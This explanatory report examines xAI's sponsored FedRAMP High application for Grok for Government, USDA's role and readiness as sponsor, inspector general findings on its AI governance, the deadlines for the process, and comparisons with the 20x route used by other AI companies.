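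A provider can run its service on a cloud host that FedRAMP has already approved and inherit some of the host's controls. The host would then supply the evidence for guards, locked doors, emergency power and fire suppression, which make up most of the 26 physical controls at Class D. The provider would still be responsible for its own application, including user accounts, logs and the model.

A provider can instead run the service on its own infrastructure and put all of it through the review. This gives the provider more control but much more to document.

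It is not publicly clear whether Grok for Government runs on xAI's own infrastructure or on an approved host. FedRAMP's record lists the route and the class but not the host. Carahsoft, the reseller, advertises xAI's "US-based infrastructure, powered by our Colossus supercomputer", which is xAI's own computing center. But that sales page is for the OneGov offer, which is separate from the FedRAMP version. xAI will probably have to bring much of Colossus into the review if the government version runs there, though the work could be considerably smaller with an approved host.

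### xAI's security record

There is little public evidence about xAI's own security. The SOC 2 audit that Carahsoft lists is useful, but a customer needs the full report to know which safeguards the auditor tested and what problems they found. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows that Grok has been in the industry group's public registry since 19 January 2026. The entry is for grok.com, the public website, and is based on a questionnaire in which a provider answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" about its controls. This self-assessment is a reasonable starting point for questions, but it is weaker evidence than an outside test.

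The Pentagon's Impact Level 5 accreditation is stronger evidence, though it may cover a different installation from the one that USDA would use.

### How reliable the reviews are

Even a completed review may establish less about a product's security than the authorization suggests. The best-documented example is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for government customers. ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorized it despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. For years, Microsoft had been unable to give reviewers the documents and evidence about encryption that they wanted. One critic called the process "security theater" and told ProPublica that the findings contradicted the common assumption that going through FedRAMP makes a product secure.

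*On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) reports that FedRAMP's approval came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice, which gave agencies considering the product some warning of FedRAMP's doubts. The approval still helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars, so the notice evidently did not deter many customers.

"Theater" seems too strong a word for the whole program. This case involved one product, so it does not show how often FedRAMP approves services that its reviewers cannot vouch for. The controls are sensible, and a company that meets them will be harder to attack. But the failure concerned a basic requirement, encryption, which is on the list even for Class B. Without the evidence, a reviewer cannot tell whether the provider has implemented it properly.

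In its 2023 presentation, FedRAMP told agencies that it kept seeing gaps in encryption, and it added an appendix in which providers must account for every use of encryption in their systems. The 2026 rules also hold the provider responsible for the accuracy of everything in its file, even when an assessor or consultant supplied the information. These changes should make omissions easier to spot and harder to blame on someone else. FedRAMP must still decide what to do when the evidence remains incomplete, as it had to with GCC High.

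If Grok is approved, an agency would do well to read the assessment and any conditions attached to it before relying on the label.

### What the review does not test

A more basic limit is that integrity, as FedRAMP uses the term, covers tampering with data but not a model's mistakes in summarizing it. Suppose USDA issues an alert about an outbreak in one county, and an employee asks Grok to summarize it. If an intruder changes the county's name in the database, that is a failure of integrity, and dozens of controls exist to prevent or detect it. But if Grok reads the correct alert and names the wrong county, inspectors would go to the wrong place even with all 409 controls working perfectly.

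A few controls come close to addressing the problem. One of them, SI-10, requires the provider to check that information entered into the system is valid. In ordinary software, this might mean rejecting a date in a price field. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so the check does little to catch a misleading question, and it does not cover the answer.

Control over changes is more useful. A chatbot usually works from a system prompt, instructions that the company writes and users do not see. If xAI treats that prompt as part of the system's configuration, an employee would need approval to rewrite it. Class D also requires the provider to respond to unauthorized changes. These rules would help USDA learn who had altered Grok and when. They would not stop xAI from approving a change that made the answers worse or more partisan, as long as the change created no security risk.

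The review also covers privacy only partly. FedRAMP deliberately left NIST's separate family of privacy controls out of its lists and asks agencies to add what their data requires. USDA would have to do that itself for farm loans. None of the 409 controls specifically forbids a company from training its models on customers' prompts. Carahsoft advertises "no-data-training policies" for xAI's tools, but an agency that cares about this should check that its contract includes that promise.

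FedRAMP did not include answer quality when it wrote criteria for prioritizing AI services. The criteria include single sign-on and other business features, separation of customers' data, demand from at least five large agencies, a place on GSA's purchasing schedule and readiness for a quick review. The criterion on AI training requires that anything a model learns from a customer's data stay with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise. These criteria apply to FedRAMP's newer 20x route, which xAI is not using.

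NIST has been working on "overlays" for AI, which may close some of the security gaps. An overlay adapts the standard controls to a particular technology by adding or removing some of them and explaining how the rest apply. An AI overlay could make clear that model weights need the same protection from tampering as code. But it would still deal with security, and would not set a limit on how many wrong answers an agency should accept. FedRAMP's list for Class D does not include an AI overlay.

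Calling all of this a defect in FedRAMP would be unfair, because nobody expects a security review of an email service to check whether the emails are true. But a chatbot writes the text itself, and people may take a government security approval as a sign that they can rely on what it writes. Other federal rules deal with biased and unsafe output, but they are not part of the 409 controls.

xAI could obtain FedRAMP High without anyone testing Grok on USDA's work, so USDA would have to do that itself. It could, for instance, have Grok summarize a few hundred old disease alerts and ask veterinarians to compare the summaries with the originals.

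## How does sponsorship lead to authorization, and how far has xAI got?

USDA has to examine Grok for Government and sign an authorization to operate (ATO) for its own use before xAI can ask FedRAMP for approval. On 23 November 2026 FedRAMP's records showed no ATO for Grok from any agency. FedRAMP will close this route to new applications on 11 June 2027.

xAI is already applying in the everyday sense, as news reports say, but FedRAMP's formal application is a form that the company submits near the end of the process, after its sponsor has signed.

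### Getting listed

The process starts with an agreement between an agency and a company. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* (2025) tells agencies to work out what they need the service for, how sensitive the data will be, and whether an already approved product could do the job. It also suggests checking that the company is ready, for instance by having a finished system and committed leadership.

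The two sides then draw up a work plan, and the agency sends FedRAMP an "in-process request". The service can then appear on the Marketplace as "In Process" if the agency agrees, according to FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Path*. By sending the request, the agency also confirms that an outside firm will test the service within six months. If USDA followed this procedure, it already had a plan and a rough testing date when Grok's "In Process" status began on 10 April 2026.

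Since July 2026, FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) has required listed companies that are preparing for certification to publish their progress at least every quarter. This is a weak check, because each company measures itself against its own goals, and FedRAMP tells companies to treat the task as marketing more than compliance. A company must also schedule its assessment within two years of its first listing, or FedRAMP will remove the entry. Grok's deadline would be April 2028, long after the route closes.

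FedRAMP recommends a kickoff meeting between the company and the agency. The company explains what its system includes, how data moves through it and which security gaps it already knows about, and the agency explains how it will reach its decision. The Playbook says salespeople are welcome, but the company must bring staff who can answer technical questions.

### The documents and the outside test

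xAI has to describe its system and explain how it meets each of the roughly 400 controls. Under the older rules, most of this goes into a long document called the system security plan.

FedRAMP advises agencies to review that plan before testing begins. For example, if xAI's diagram left out the service that Grok uses to search the web, USDA could notice and xAI could quickly correct it. Otherwise, the assessor might have to return after the test to check the missing service. An agency may instead choose to receive all the documents at once, which is simpler to organize but makes it more likely that problems will be found late.

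An independent assessor, a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes, does the testing. It checks whether the controls work as xAI describes them, reviews scans for known software flaws and tries to break in. It then reports its findings and recommends whether FedRAMP should authorize the service. xAI responds with a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the remaining weaknesses and a date for fixing each one.

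xAI hires and pays the assessor, as companies do with their financial auditors. This saves the government money, but it gives the assessor a reason to keep its client happy. FedRAMP's main protection is that the sponsor and then its own staff read the report.

There is no public figure for xAI's spending. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP Marketplace Explained* says the agency path costs millions of dollars and takes 12 to 36 months. Knox sells a competing route that it says takes about 90 days, so it has an interest in making the agency path look slow and expensive. xAI bears most of the cost because it pays for the engineering, the documents and the assessor. USDA contributes mainly staff time, and FedRAMP pays for its own reviewers.

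### What USDA has to decide

USDA's reviewers receive the assessor's report and xAI's plan at least two weeks before a meeting to discuss them. They look for gaps and contradictions, such as a diagram that shows data going somewhere the text doesn't mention. They can ask xAI to fix a weakness before going further, and they can send the assessor back to check anything important it missed, such as whether the system encrypts stored data.

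Some weaknesses will remain, and USDA must decide which ones to accept. xAI may ask USDA to treat a finding as a false alarm or as less serious than the assessor thought, and USDA must approve or reject each request. USDA must also accept any risk from a component that the service needs but the assessor did not test. Grok's live search could be one such component if xAI kept it outside the boundary of the review.

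USDA's authorizing official, the senior employee who signs the ATO, makes the final decision. USDA is then responsible for that decision and for its own data. It does not vouch for Grok to other agencies, and each one that uses the service must oversee its own use.

In practice, other agencies depend heavily on how well the sponsor does its work. USDA's questions will shape the file those agencies read, so they may not think to raise anything USDA doesn't ask about.

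### FedRAMP's own review

After the official signs the letter, USDA sends it to FedRAMP, and xAI submits its application and supporting documents. FedRAMP requires the company to apply directly rather than through a consultant or its assessor. For a High service, the documents stay in the company's repository, where FedRAMP's reviewers can read them.

FedRAMP reviews applications in the order they arrive. It checks that the documents are complete and that every weakness in the assessor's report also appears in the company's plan. If something is unclear, the reviewers contact the people involved. They then make a recommendation to FedRAMP's leadership, which decides. Approved companies usually get a list of things to do afterward.

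The Playbook calls FedRAMP's step "a cursory review". That makes sense if the sponsor has been thorough, since a second full examination would waste months. But it leaves FedRAMP poorly placed to make up for a weak review by the sponsor. In the Microsoft case, Dudley and Burke found breakdowns at every stage of the process, so later reviewers cannot be counted on to catch what earlier ones missed.

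### What other agencies decide for themselves

Even if FedRAMP approves Grok, another agency, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, would need its own authorization to operate (ATO). Its officials would have to decide which data to allow, whether the remaining weaknesses are acceptable, and how to configure the service, including who gets an account.

Agencies would have less freedom to demand more security. The preview draft of agency rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May forbids them to add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head, or someone acting for the head, finds a demonstrable need. Agencies may still ask questions, but they must tell FedRAMP when they request extra material.

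The aim is to stop agencies from repeating the review under another name. The draft refers only to security requirements, so it apparently would not prevent an agency from testing whether Grok's answers are accurate. An agency that dislikes the results can decline to use the chatbot.

### After approval

After approval, companies under the older system must send agencies an updated list of weaknesses every month and undergo an assessment every year. Schellman's *The New FedRAMP Era is Here* (2026), a guide by an accounting firm that carries out these assessments, explains that the new rules replace much of this with a report every three months, followed by a meeting open to agency customers. Each agency must read the reports and tell FedRAMP about any concern serious enough that it might stop using the service.

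Time limits for dealing with security flaws are much tighter at Class D, the top level. According to Schellman, a Class D company has 12 hours to act on the most dangerous kind of flaw, compared with eight days for a Class B company. These are flaws that attackers could probably exploit over the internet with very serious effects on agencies.

The rules on changes to a service could matter even more for a chatbot, because AI companies replace their models often. A company must announce its plan for a "transformative" change at least 30 business days ahead, but for a smaller, "adaptive" change it only has to tell agencies within 10 business days after finishing.

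Schellman's guide does not specify which kind of change a new model would be. If xAI treated a new version of Grok as adaptive, USDA could spend weeks checking the chatbot's summaries of disease alerts and then learn that xAI had already replaced the model. A careful agency would agree with xAI on how to classify new models before signing.

### Where xAI stood in late November

On 23 November, FedRAMP's record for xAI's sponsored Class D application (FR2618542150) still showed zero authorizations and the same "in process" status as on 10 April.

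The record is very probably Grok's, though the evidence is circumstantial. Its route and level match those xAI was reportedly seeking, and its status date is the last working day before Fast Company broke the story. FedRAMP's public list from May names xAI's Grok for Government as a Rev5 service, also with no authorizations. Without the date, these details would not be enough to identify the record, because Cloudflare, Citrix and AvePoint all had High versions of their products with no authorizations on the same list, but the date makes a coincidence unlikely.

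If USDA and xAI kept to the six-month rule, testing should have started by about 10 October. The status stays "in process" while the assessor tests Grok, xAI fixes problems and USDA decides whether to authorize it, so Grok could be near the beginning of this stage or waiting for a signature.

The zero is more informative because the count includes every ATO letter, whether from the first agency or a later one. FedRAMP therefore had no record of a letter from USDA 227 days after the status began. The first public sign of real progress would probably be a count of one or a new status of "FedRAMP In Process", which would mean the file had moved from USDA to FedRAMP. Neither xAI nor USDA appears to have announced an authorization by early December.

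### New rules in the middle of the process

On 24 June 2026, about ten weeks after Grok's status began, FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026. Companies on xAI's route could start using them in July. The rules become compulsory on 1 January 2027 for anyone seeking a first certification, so xAI will have to follow them unless it finishes before then. It had no ATO in late November, so finishing in time looks very unlikely.

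The new rules still require a sponsor on this route, but they change the paperwork. A short overview of the service and a Security Decision Record replace the system security plan. The record explains how the company meets each control and must be kept current. Each document needs a human-readable version and a JSON version that software can process. If xAI began writing in the spring with the old templates, it will have to convert that work, though the facts about its system should carry over.

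The rules also require the outside assessment to be no more than three months old when the company applies. If it is older, the assessor can update it by reviewing what has changed, but after nine months the company needs a new one. In the seven days before applying, the company must also check that its own documents still describe the system correctly.

For example, if the assessor finished on 15 January 2027, xAI could apply with that assessment until 15 April. In those three months, USDA would have to review the report, wait for any important fixes and sign the ATO. If USDA took until May, xAI would have to pay for an update but would not need a new assessment. An assessment from as early as mid-September 2026 could still support an application in the last days before the deadline if the assessor updated it.

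A poor application could lengthen the process. In a February notice about its plans for the rules, FedRAMP (2026) described a one-month penalty for companies that submit clearly inadequate documents or need repeated requests for information, but said it would not penalize minor, easily corrected mistakes.

### Can xAI make the deadline?

FedRAMP says it will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Its wording leaves some doubt about whether an application sent that day would count, so applying earlier would be safer. On 10 April 2026, xAI had 427 days, or about 14 months, until that date. By 23 November, 200 days were left.

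| Date | What happens | Days since 10 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | Grok's "in process" status begins | 0 |
| 10 October 2026 | Testing should have started, under the six-month rule | 183 |
| 23 November 2026 | Status unchanged, with no authorizations | 227 |
| 1 January 2027 | Consolidated Rules become compulsory | 266 |
| 14 March 2027 | Grok's 42-cent OneGov price expires | 338 |
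| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP closes Rev5 to new applications | 427 |
| 10 April 2028 | Two years after the status began | 731 |

In April, FedScoop cited an estimate from the same accounting firm that the process could take "a couple of years". If it took two years from 10 April 2026, xAI would finish ten months too late.

The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because the estimate covers the whole process, including FedRAMP's review, while the 11 June deadline is only for submitting the application. xAI may also have started well before its listing, since its September 2025 purchasing deal already mentioned FedRAMP. Two full years from then would still end in September 2027, but FedRAMP's review could take up the last few months. Evidence from the Pentagon's Impact Level 5 review could also save xAI some time.

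xAI can probably make the deadline if the assessor has finished testing by early spring and USDA acts quickly. It has little time to resolve a serious problem, such as a failed test or a dispute over what belongs inside the authorization boundary. USDA's pace, which xAI cannot control, may be the bigger risk.

The cheap OneGov price will almost certainly end before approval arrives, since Carahsoft gives its last day as 14 March 2027.

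### If xAI misses it

The natural alternative to sponsorship is FedRAMP 20x, the newer route on which FedRAMP takes the sponsor's place. In July, FedRAMP (2026) said it expected to pilot 20x at Class D in late 2026 and to offer it formally in early 2027. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) puts the pilot in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027).

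If FedRAMP keeps to its plan, 20x Class D will open before xAI's current route closes. That plan may be optimistic, because FedRAMP began working with early adopters at Classes B and C about a year before it opened those levels to everyone on 31 August 2026, and it hopes to do the same for Class D, the most demanding class, in a few months. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the first full Class C certification came on 3 November. If Class D also takes about a year to prepare, xAI would have no open route to High for some months after June 2027.

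Switching to 20x would also take work. 20x relies on automated checks of a company's security, and Class D requires at least four for each of FedRAMP's security indicators, compared with two at Class C. Much of xAI's engineering would still be useful, but the company would have to present its evidence differently. xAI could start on 20x now and keep USDA's sponsorship, since FedRAMP allows a company to hold both kinds of certification for one service. FedRAMP strongly discourages this because it adds complexity, but it might be worthwhile for a company facing a deadline.

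xAI could also aim lower. Class C on 20x is already open and would suit much ordinary office work, including most of what USDA does with loans and benefits. xAI would have to make a new application to move up to Class D later.

Class A, the entry level, is easier still, because a company can qualify with a recent SOC 2 Type 2 audit. Carahsoft says Grok Enterprise meets that standard. xAI would need to show that the audit is less than 12 months old and covers the right service. Schellman notes that agencies should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the company is working toward a higher class.

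If USDA withdrew, xAI would have to find another agency willing to sponsor it at High, wait for 20x Class D or settle for a lower class. In August 2026 FedRAMP opened a temporary "Lost Sponsor" route for companies whose agencies had dropped out, but only at Classes B and C. A replacement agency might accept much of the existing assessment, but it would still have to do its own review and sign its own ATO before June.

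None of these deadlines would prevent USDA from using Grok under its own ATO, provided that its official had signed one.

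## Why would the Agriculture Department sponsor Grok, and is it ready to?

USDA has given little public explanation of why it chose Grok. It plans to use AI much more widely, but its AI chief has warned that it lacks the resources to review commercial products properly. In May 2026, a month after the sponsorship became public, USDA's inspector general reported that 73 of the department's 82 working AI uses had started without an authorization to operate (ATO). USDA must now decide whether to give Grok that approval. The department has a fairly strong general security program, so it can probably handle the conventional part of the review, but it looks much less ready to judge the risks that come with a chatbot.

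### What USDA wants from AI

In a strategy published in September 2025, USDA said it aimed to lead the government in AI adoption within two years. Most of the projects it described are specialized tools that have little to do with chatbots. For example, small meat packers can already send in photographs of ribeye steaks for grading instead of paying for a grader's visit, and USDA wants AI to help assess the photographs. The Forest Service uses AI to detect wildfires early and to map timber. Other projects would identify pests, analyze foreign ownership of farmland and look for improper payments.

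A chatbot would fit best in lending and office work. USDA's loan systems are old and hard to connect, and none of them used AI when the strategy came out. USDA thought AI could show farmers their loan options, answer questions about applications and help staff evaluate risk. It promised that a person would review the AI's findings and that AI would not make final loan decisions.

USDA had also explored a chatbot for questions from the public. Six teams at a student hackathon built prototypes in 24 hours on Amazon's cloud service. The strategy does not mention xAI or Grok.

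USDA's chief data and AI officer was more candid about the obstacles. In *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Alvares (2025) listed four difficulties with reviewing commercial software that contains generative AI. USDA had few people to read the terms of service, did not adequately assess the products' guardrails, did too little testing of their limitations, and struggled to find out basic facts such as which model a product used. Those basic facts, at least, should be easy to find out for Grok. Alvares also warned that tight funding increased the risk of "improper deployments". According to USDA's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), the plan went to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in September 2025, about seven months before the sponsorship became public.

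USDA has some checks of its own. Its Generative AI Review Board, whose members come from offices including security, legal and civil rights, had considered more than 30 proposals by October 2025 and let over two dozen proceed to an exploration phase. A volunteer "red team" also tries to get around the guardrails of AI products before USDA releases them. Alvares reported that the volunteers had found major problems that ordinary IT testing had not caught. The red team could test behavior that a FedRAMP review does not cover, but USDA does not appear to have said whether the team or the board has examined Grok.

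### Is Grok among USDA's reported uses?

USDA's *Super Intelligence Inventory*, a yearly disclosure of its AI uses, has a main list and a much shorter "consolidated" one. Both date from January 2026, about three months before the sponsorship became public.

No public report places Grok on either list. Reuters reviewed the combined federal inventory and described uses of Grok only at other agencies. This does not quite rule out a small trial at USDA, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) did not require a separate entry for every use of an ordinary commercial product. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that some agencies published separate lists of such products for the first time that year, often including chatbots.

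The next inventory should be more useful because it will be the first to cover the months after April 2026. If it lists Grok, the entry should show whether USDA is still planning to use the chatbot, testing it or using it regularly.

### Stated and inferred reasons

USDA says it is sponsoring Grok because it wants to use the chatbot itself, for what it described to Fast Company as a range of applications. That explains why it might want an approved chatbot, but not why it chose xAI's. USDA does not appear to have published any comparison of Grok with chatbots that FedRAMP had already approved.

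Price is a weak explanation, since Grok's rivals were almost as cheap and its promotional offer does not cover the FedRAMP version. USDA's work on wildfires and animal disease could explain its interest in High authorization, though the strategy mostly describes specialized prediction tools for that work.

Others may suspect a political motive. *USDA CIO Sam Berry departs role to focus on farmer record modernization* (Will, 2026) describes Berry, USDA's chief information officer when the application began, as a former associate of Musk's DOGE team. Berry had replaced Gary Washington, the longtime CIO, in 2025. The connection is worth asking about because DOGE had promoted Grok elsewhere in government, but no public evidence shows that Berry chose Grok or that the choice was a favor to Musk. In 2025 the White House ordered Grok restored to GSA's purchasing list, but there is no public sign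 of a similar order to USDA.

A simpler explanation, also an inference, is that USDA wanted to adopt AI quickly, as OMB was urging agencies to do, and xAI needed a sponsor.

Berry left the post in September 2026 to work on "One Farmer, One File", a project to create a single record for each farmer. The project is part of a $300 million agreement with the data company Palantir. USDA has not announced any link between the project and Grok. If USDA connected them, a fault in Grok could expose far more than one farmer's loan application, and the department would need to reconsider the data's sensitivity.

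### What the inspectors found

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) is USDA's internal watchdog. Its report *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, dated 12 May 2026, covers all 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. From July 2025 to March 2026, inspectors interviewed officials and compared the department's records with federal and USDA rules. They used the 2024 inventory because USDA did not publish the next one until January 2026. The department's AI work includes estimating corn and soybean yields and making recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls* (2026).

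USDA's rules require an ATO for every IT system, including cloud services that contractors provide. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses went into operation without an ATO. Those 73 were also missing from USDA's database of security records. Of the nine uses that had an ATO, two lacked required documents in the database, so only seven of the 82 had both an ATO and the required records.

The figure may somewhat overstate the problem at USDA. Some of the 73 could have been features of larger systems that had their own ATOs, and Alvares had planned to spend fiscal 2026 identifying authorized systems that contained AI. The inspectors did not draw this distinction, and USDA accepted their finding. Even when AI was only a feature of an authorized system, someone should have considered what new risks it brought.

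The inspectors also checked whether USDA had met OMB's requirements for agencies that use AI.

| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | 2 June 2025 | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Update department policies to cover AI | 29 December 2025 | No |
| Develop a generative AI policy | 29 December 2025 | No |
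| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every year | Yes |
| Apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI | 3 April 2026 | No |

USDA made the appointment and published the documents, but missed the requirements that would have most changed how staff used AI. The last deadline passed a week before Grok's FedRAMP "in process" status began.

USDA had not produced the generative AI policy that OMB required, but employees had some rules to follow under interim guidance from October 2023. Government Executive therefore went a little too far in writing that the department had no generative AI policy at all. Alvares had expected a new AI regulation with a section on generative AI to come out in fall 2025, but officials told the inspectors that they had not updated or developed any AI policies or procedures.

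AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether someone gets credit or a public benefit. The inspectors chose eight uses that seemed likely to qualify, asked for the paperwork, and found that the chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the required reviews. Seven months earlier, Alvares had written that the chief AI officer reviewed every use in the inventory for this purpose. Because the inspectors picked the eight uses by judgment, their finding can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole department.

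The definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a loan officer reads Grok's summary of a farmer's file and then refuses the loan. USDA could argue that the summary was not the principal basis for the refusal because the officer made the decision. But if Grok left out a good year's income, the farmer might have lost the loan because of the summary. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is the principal basis for a decision.

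The inspectors also could not confirm that the list of 82 uses was complete, because USDA relied on the people running AI projects to report them. They warned that this could hide "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the IT department's approval.

They gave one cause for these problems: USDA had put the adoption of AI ahead of security and governance.

### What USDA promised to fix

USDA agreed with the finding and all four recommendations in a reply dated 7 May 2026.

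| Recommendation | USDA's plan | Due date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure staff assess whether AI uses are high-impact | Require OMB's assessment form for every use | 30 September 2026 | Overdue or completed without a public announcement |
| Update policies to cover AI | Review IT policies and revise them where needed | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Keep the AI inventory current | Add an AI checklist to all IT purchases, with approval by the chief AI officer | 30 June 2026 | Overdue or completed without a public announcement |
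| Assess risk and decide on an ATO before allowing AI on the network | Create a process for reviewing new and existing systems that add AI | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |

USDA may have met the two earlier dates without announcing it. The department has to send evidence of completion to its own chief financial officer's office, and for the purchasing checklist it can do that without publishing anything. For the assessment form, the inspectors asked for a published department-wide regulation, and there is no public report that USDA has issued one. The inspectors allowed a year for final action on every recommendation.

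Still, USDA has let similar plans slip before. The regulation expected in fall 2025 was not in place when the inspectors finished their work. In October 2025 Alvares wrote that USDA was exploring a contract for outside testing of AI products and, in the meantime, was relying on evidence and "testimonials" from the people in charge of those products. In March 2026 it was still exploring the contract and had no completion date.

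The fourth recommendation matters most for Grok because USDA will rely on the arrangements the inspectors criticized if it signs an ATO before the new process is ready.

### How far the findings apply to Grok

The inspectors examined whether USDA had made a decision about accepting the risk of running a system, which is the same kind of decision it must make as a sponsor. They did not examine Grok or the sponsorship, and the uses they studied came from an inventory that was more than a year old when the application began.

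The main failure the inspectors found was that USDA had often skipped this decision. USDA cannot skip it for Grok and still complete the sponsorship, because FedRAMP needs the signed ATO letter. USDA will also have an outside assessor's report to work from, which it may not have had for a small internal project. The quality of Grok's review will depend on how carefully USDA reads that report and questions xAI, and the inspectors' figures give little evidence of how well USDA did the reviews it carried out.

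Another risk is that employees will start using Grok before anyone signs the ATO. USDA allowed this for most of its earlier AI uses, though there is no public evidence that it has happened with Grok.

USDA did much better in a wider security audit. USDA OIG (2025) gave the department the top rating on a five-level scale for responding to attacks, and the second-highest for identifying risks, protecting systems and detecting intruders. Governance and recovery got the middle rating. The auditors made 11 new recommendations, and 14 of 28 earlier ones were still open. The department has also issued authorizations to operate for other cloud products, so it has experience with this kind of review. It seems weaker at applying its security practices to AI.

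### The FedRAMP exception

In its reply, USDA promised to do a risk assessment of AI where one was needed and no other existed, "e.g. via FedRAMP authorization". This exception for AI that has already been assessed could cause trouble for a sponsor. USDA OIG left it out of its summary of the reply and accepted the plan.

The exception makes sense for most products. If another agency has sponsored a service and FedRAMP has approved it, USDA can save time by using the existing evidence. But USDA is Grok's sponsor, so FedRAMP's approval would rest partly on USDA's own review. If USDA treated that approval as a substitute for a risk assessment, it would be relying on its own earlier work.

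The order of events gives some protection, because USDA has to sign its ATO before FedRAMP can approve Grok and so cannot cite a FedRAMP authorization to justify that first decision. The outside assessor also does its own tests, so the evidence would not come only from USDA.

The exception could do more harm later. Suppose USDA approves Grok for summarizing loan files, and FedRAMP then authorizes the service. A year later, another office wants to use it for animal-disease alerts. Someone could cite the FedRAMP authorization as the risk assessment for the new use, even though neither FedRAMP nor USDA had tested Grok on disease alerts. USDA's plan still calls for a separate impact analysis, which might catch the problem. It would be safer to exclude products that USDA sponsors from the exception, or to require a new assessment whenever the use changes.

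### Fewer people to do the reviewing

USDA took on this work after losing many of its staff. USDA OIG's *U.S. Department of Agriculture Staffing Levels* (2025) counted 20,306 departures, or 18 percent of the workforce, between 12 January and 14 June 2025. About three-quarters of these people had accepted the government's deferred resignation offer, and OIG counted them as departures from the date they agreed, even if they had not yet left.

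The chief information officer's office lost 357 of its 1,580 employees, or 23 percent. The general counsel's office and the civil rights office, which both have seats on the Generative AI Review Board, lost 23 percent and 34 percent. The animal and plant health service, whose veterinarians would be well placed to check Grok's summaries of disease alerts, lost a quarter of its staff. These figures do not show how many of the people who left had reviewed software, or how many people USDA has hired since.

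USDA did not confirm a successor when Berry stepped down, but Will cites a Federal News Network report that Tony Brannum, the chief information security officer, would take over temporarily. The chief information security officer is also supposed to help create the new process for reviewing AI, due at the end of December. If Brannum is doing both jobs, he may have to split his time between that process and the Grok review.

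In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at USDA, said the cuts were affecting how the department could supervise AI. He was speaking at an industry event in Washington about the common advice to keep a "human in the loop", so that a person checks what AI does. "I think that's untenable in our industry or in government," he said, because "we just don't have the resources anymore." According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

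Rojas was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the article does not mention Grok. Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and to run without a person only if the agency had analyzed its networks, separated them properly and adopted "a really good risk management framework". Rojas also called for national rules on AI and partly disagreed with the administration's approach, which Rojas described as hands-off.

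The remarks are one official's view and do not change USDA policy, but they seem to conflict with the department's promise a year earlier that a person would review AI's findings on loan applications. If USDA lacks the staff to do that, it should limit what it lets Grok do. USDA's network security may well meet Rojas's conditions, given its good ratings in the 2025 audit, but its risk management for AI did not meet OMB's minimum requirements when the inspectors reported in May.

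## How does xAI's route compare with those of other AI companies?

xAI is trying for a higher level than OpenAI or Perplexity, which both won approval through FedRAMP 20x without a sponsor. But High would not set Grok apart, because Google and Anthropic already offer chatbots at that level. xAI does not appear to have explained why it went through a sponsor. The likeliest reason is that in April 2026 it had no other way to get High for a service of its own.

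### The priority scheme for AI

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of federal agencies' technology chiefs, asked FedRAMP to speed up its reviews of chatbots. According to GSA, the council called the request urgent in a letter dated 12 August. A scheme to prioritize these reviews took effect six days later.

FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions, and a service has to meet all of them:

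- It has the account tools a large office needs: single sign-on, role-based access, real-time analytics and SCIM, a standard for adding and removing users automatically.
- It keeps each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the two dozen large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council itself recommends it.
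- Agencies can buy it through GSA's purchasing schedule.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of joining the scheme.

Companies that qualify for the scheme get extra help from FedRAMP and can submit their evidence at any time, but they still have to pass the review. The scheme began with the 20x pilot for Low authorization, so it would not have taken xAI straight to High.

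FedRAMP accepted ChatGPT for priority status on 2 September 2025. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, followed that autumn, and on 19 November GSA (2025) described it as one of only two AI services with that status. xAI therefore did not have priority status nearly two months after its OneGov deal. There is no public sign that it applied then or later. Its absence from FedRAMP's list of prioritized services doesn't rule out a later application, because the list names only ChatGPT Enterprise and omits Perplexity, which also qualified.

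xAI could probably have met some of the conditions. Grok was back on GSA's schedule by the end of August 2025, and Carahsoft advertises role-based access. Demand is harder to judge. Four of the agencies that had reported small uses of xAI's products by early 2026 count as large under the act, and USDA would make five. But FedRAMP's criteria do not define "demand", and a trial by a few software engineers may not be enough. The two-month condition could have been a bigger obstacle if Grok for Government runs in xAI's own data center, since 20x was not designed for such services.

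### How 20x checks a service

FedRAMP 20x starts from a list of "key security indicators", which are results that a secure service should be able to demonstrate. The list is much shorter than the roughly 400 written control descriptions required on xAI's route. FedRAMP describes the indicators as a summary layer that aligns with the NIST controls, so the two routes have much the same security aims.

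Anecdotes, a company that sells compliance software, counts 46 indicators at Class C, 41 of which are compulsory at Class B. It uses backups to show how an indicator differs from a Rev5 control. The control requires a company to describe its plans for backup and recovery. The matching indicator requires machine-readable proof that the backups meet the company's recovery targets and that the company keeps testing whether it can restore them.

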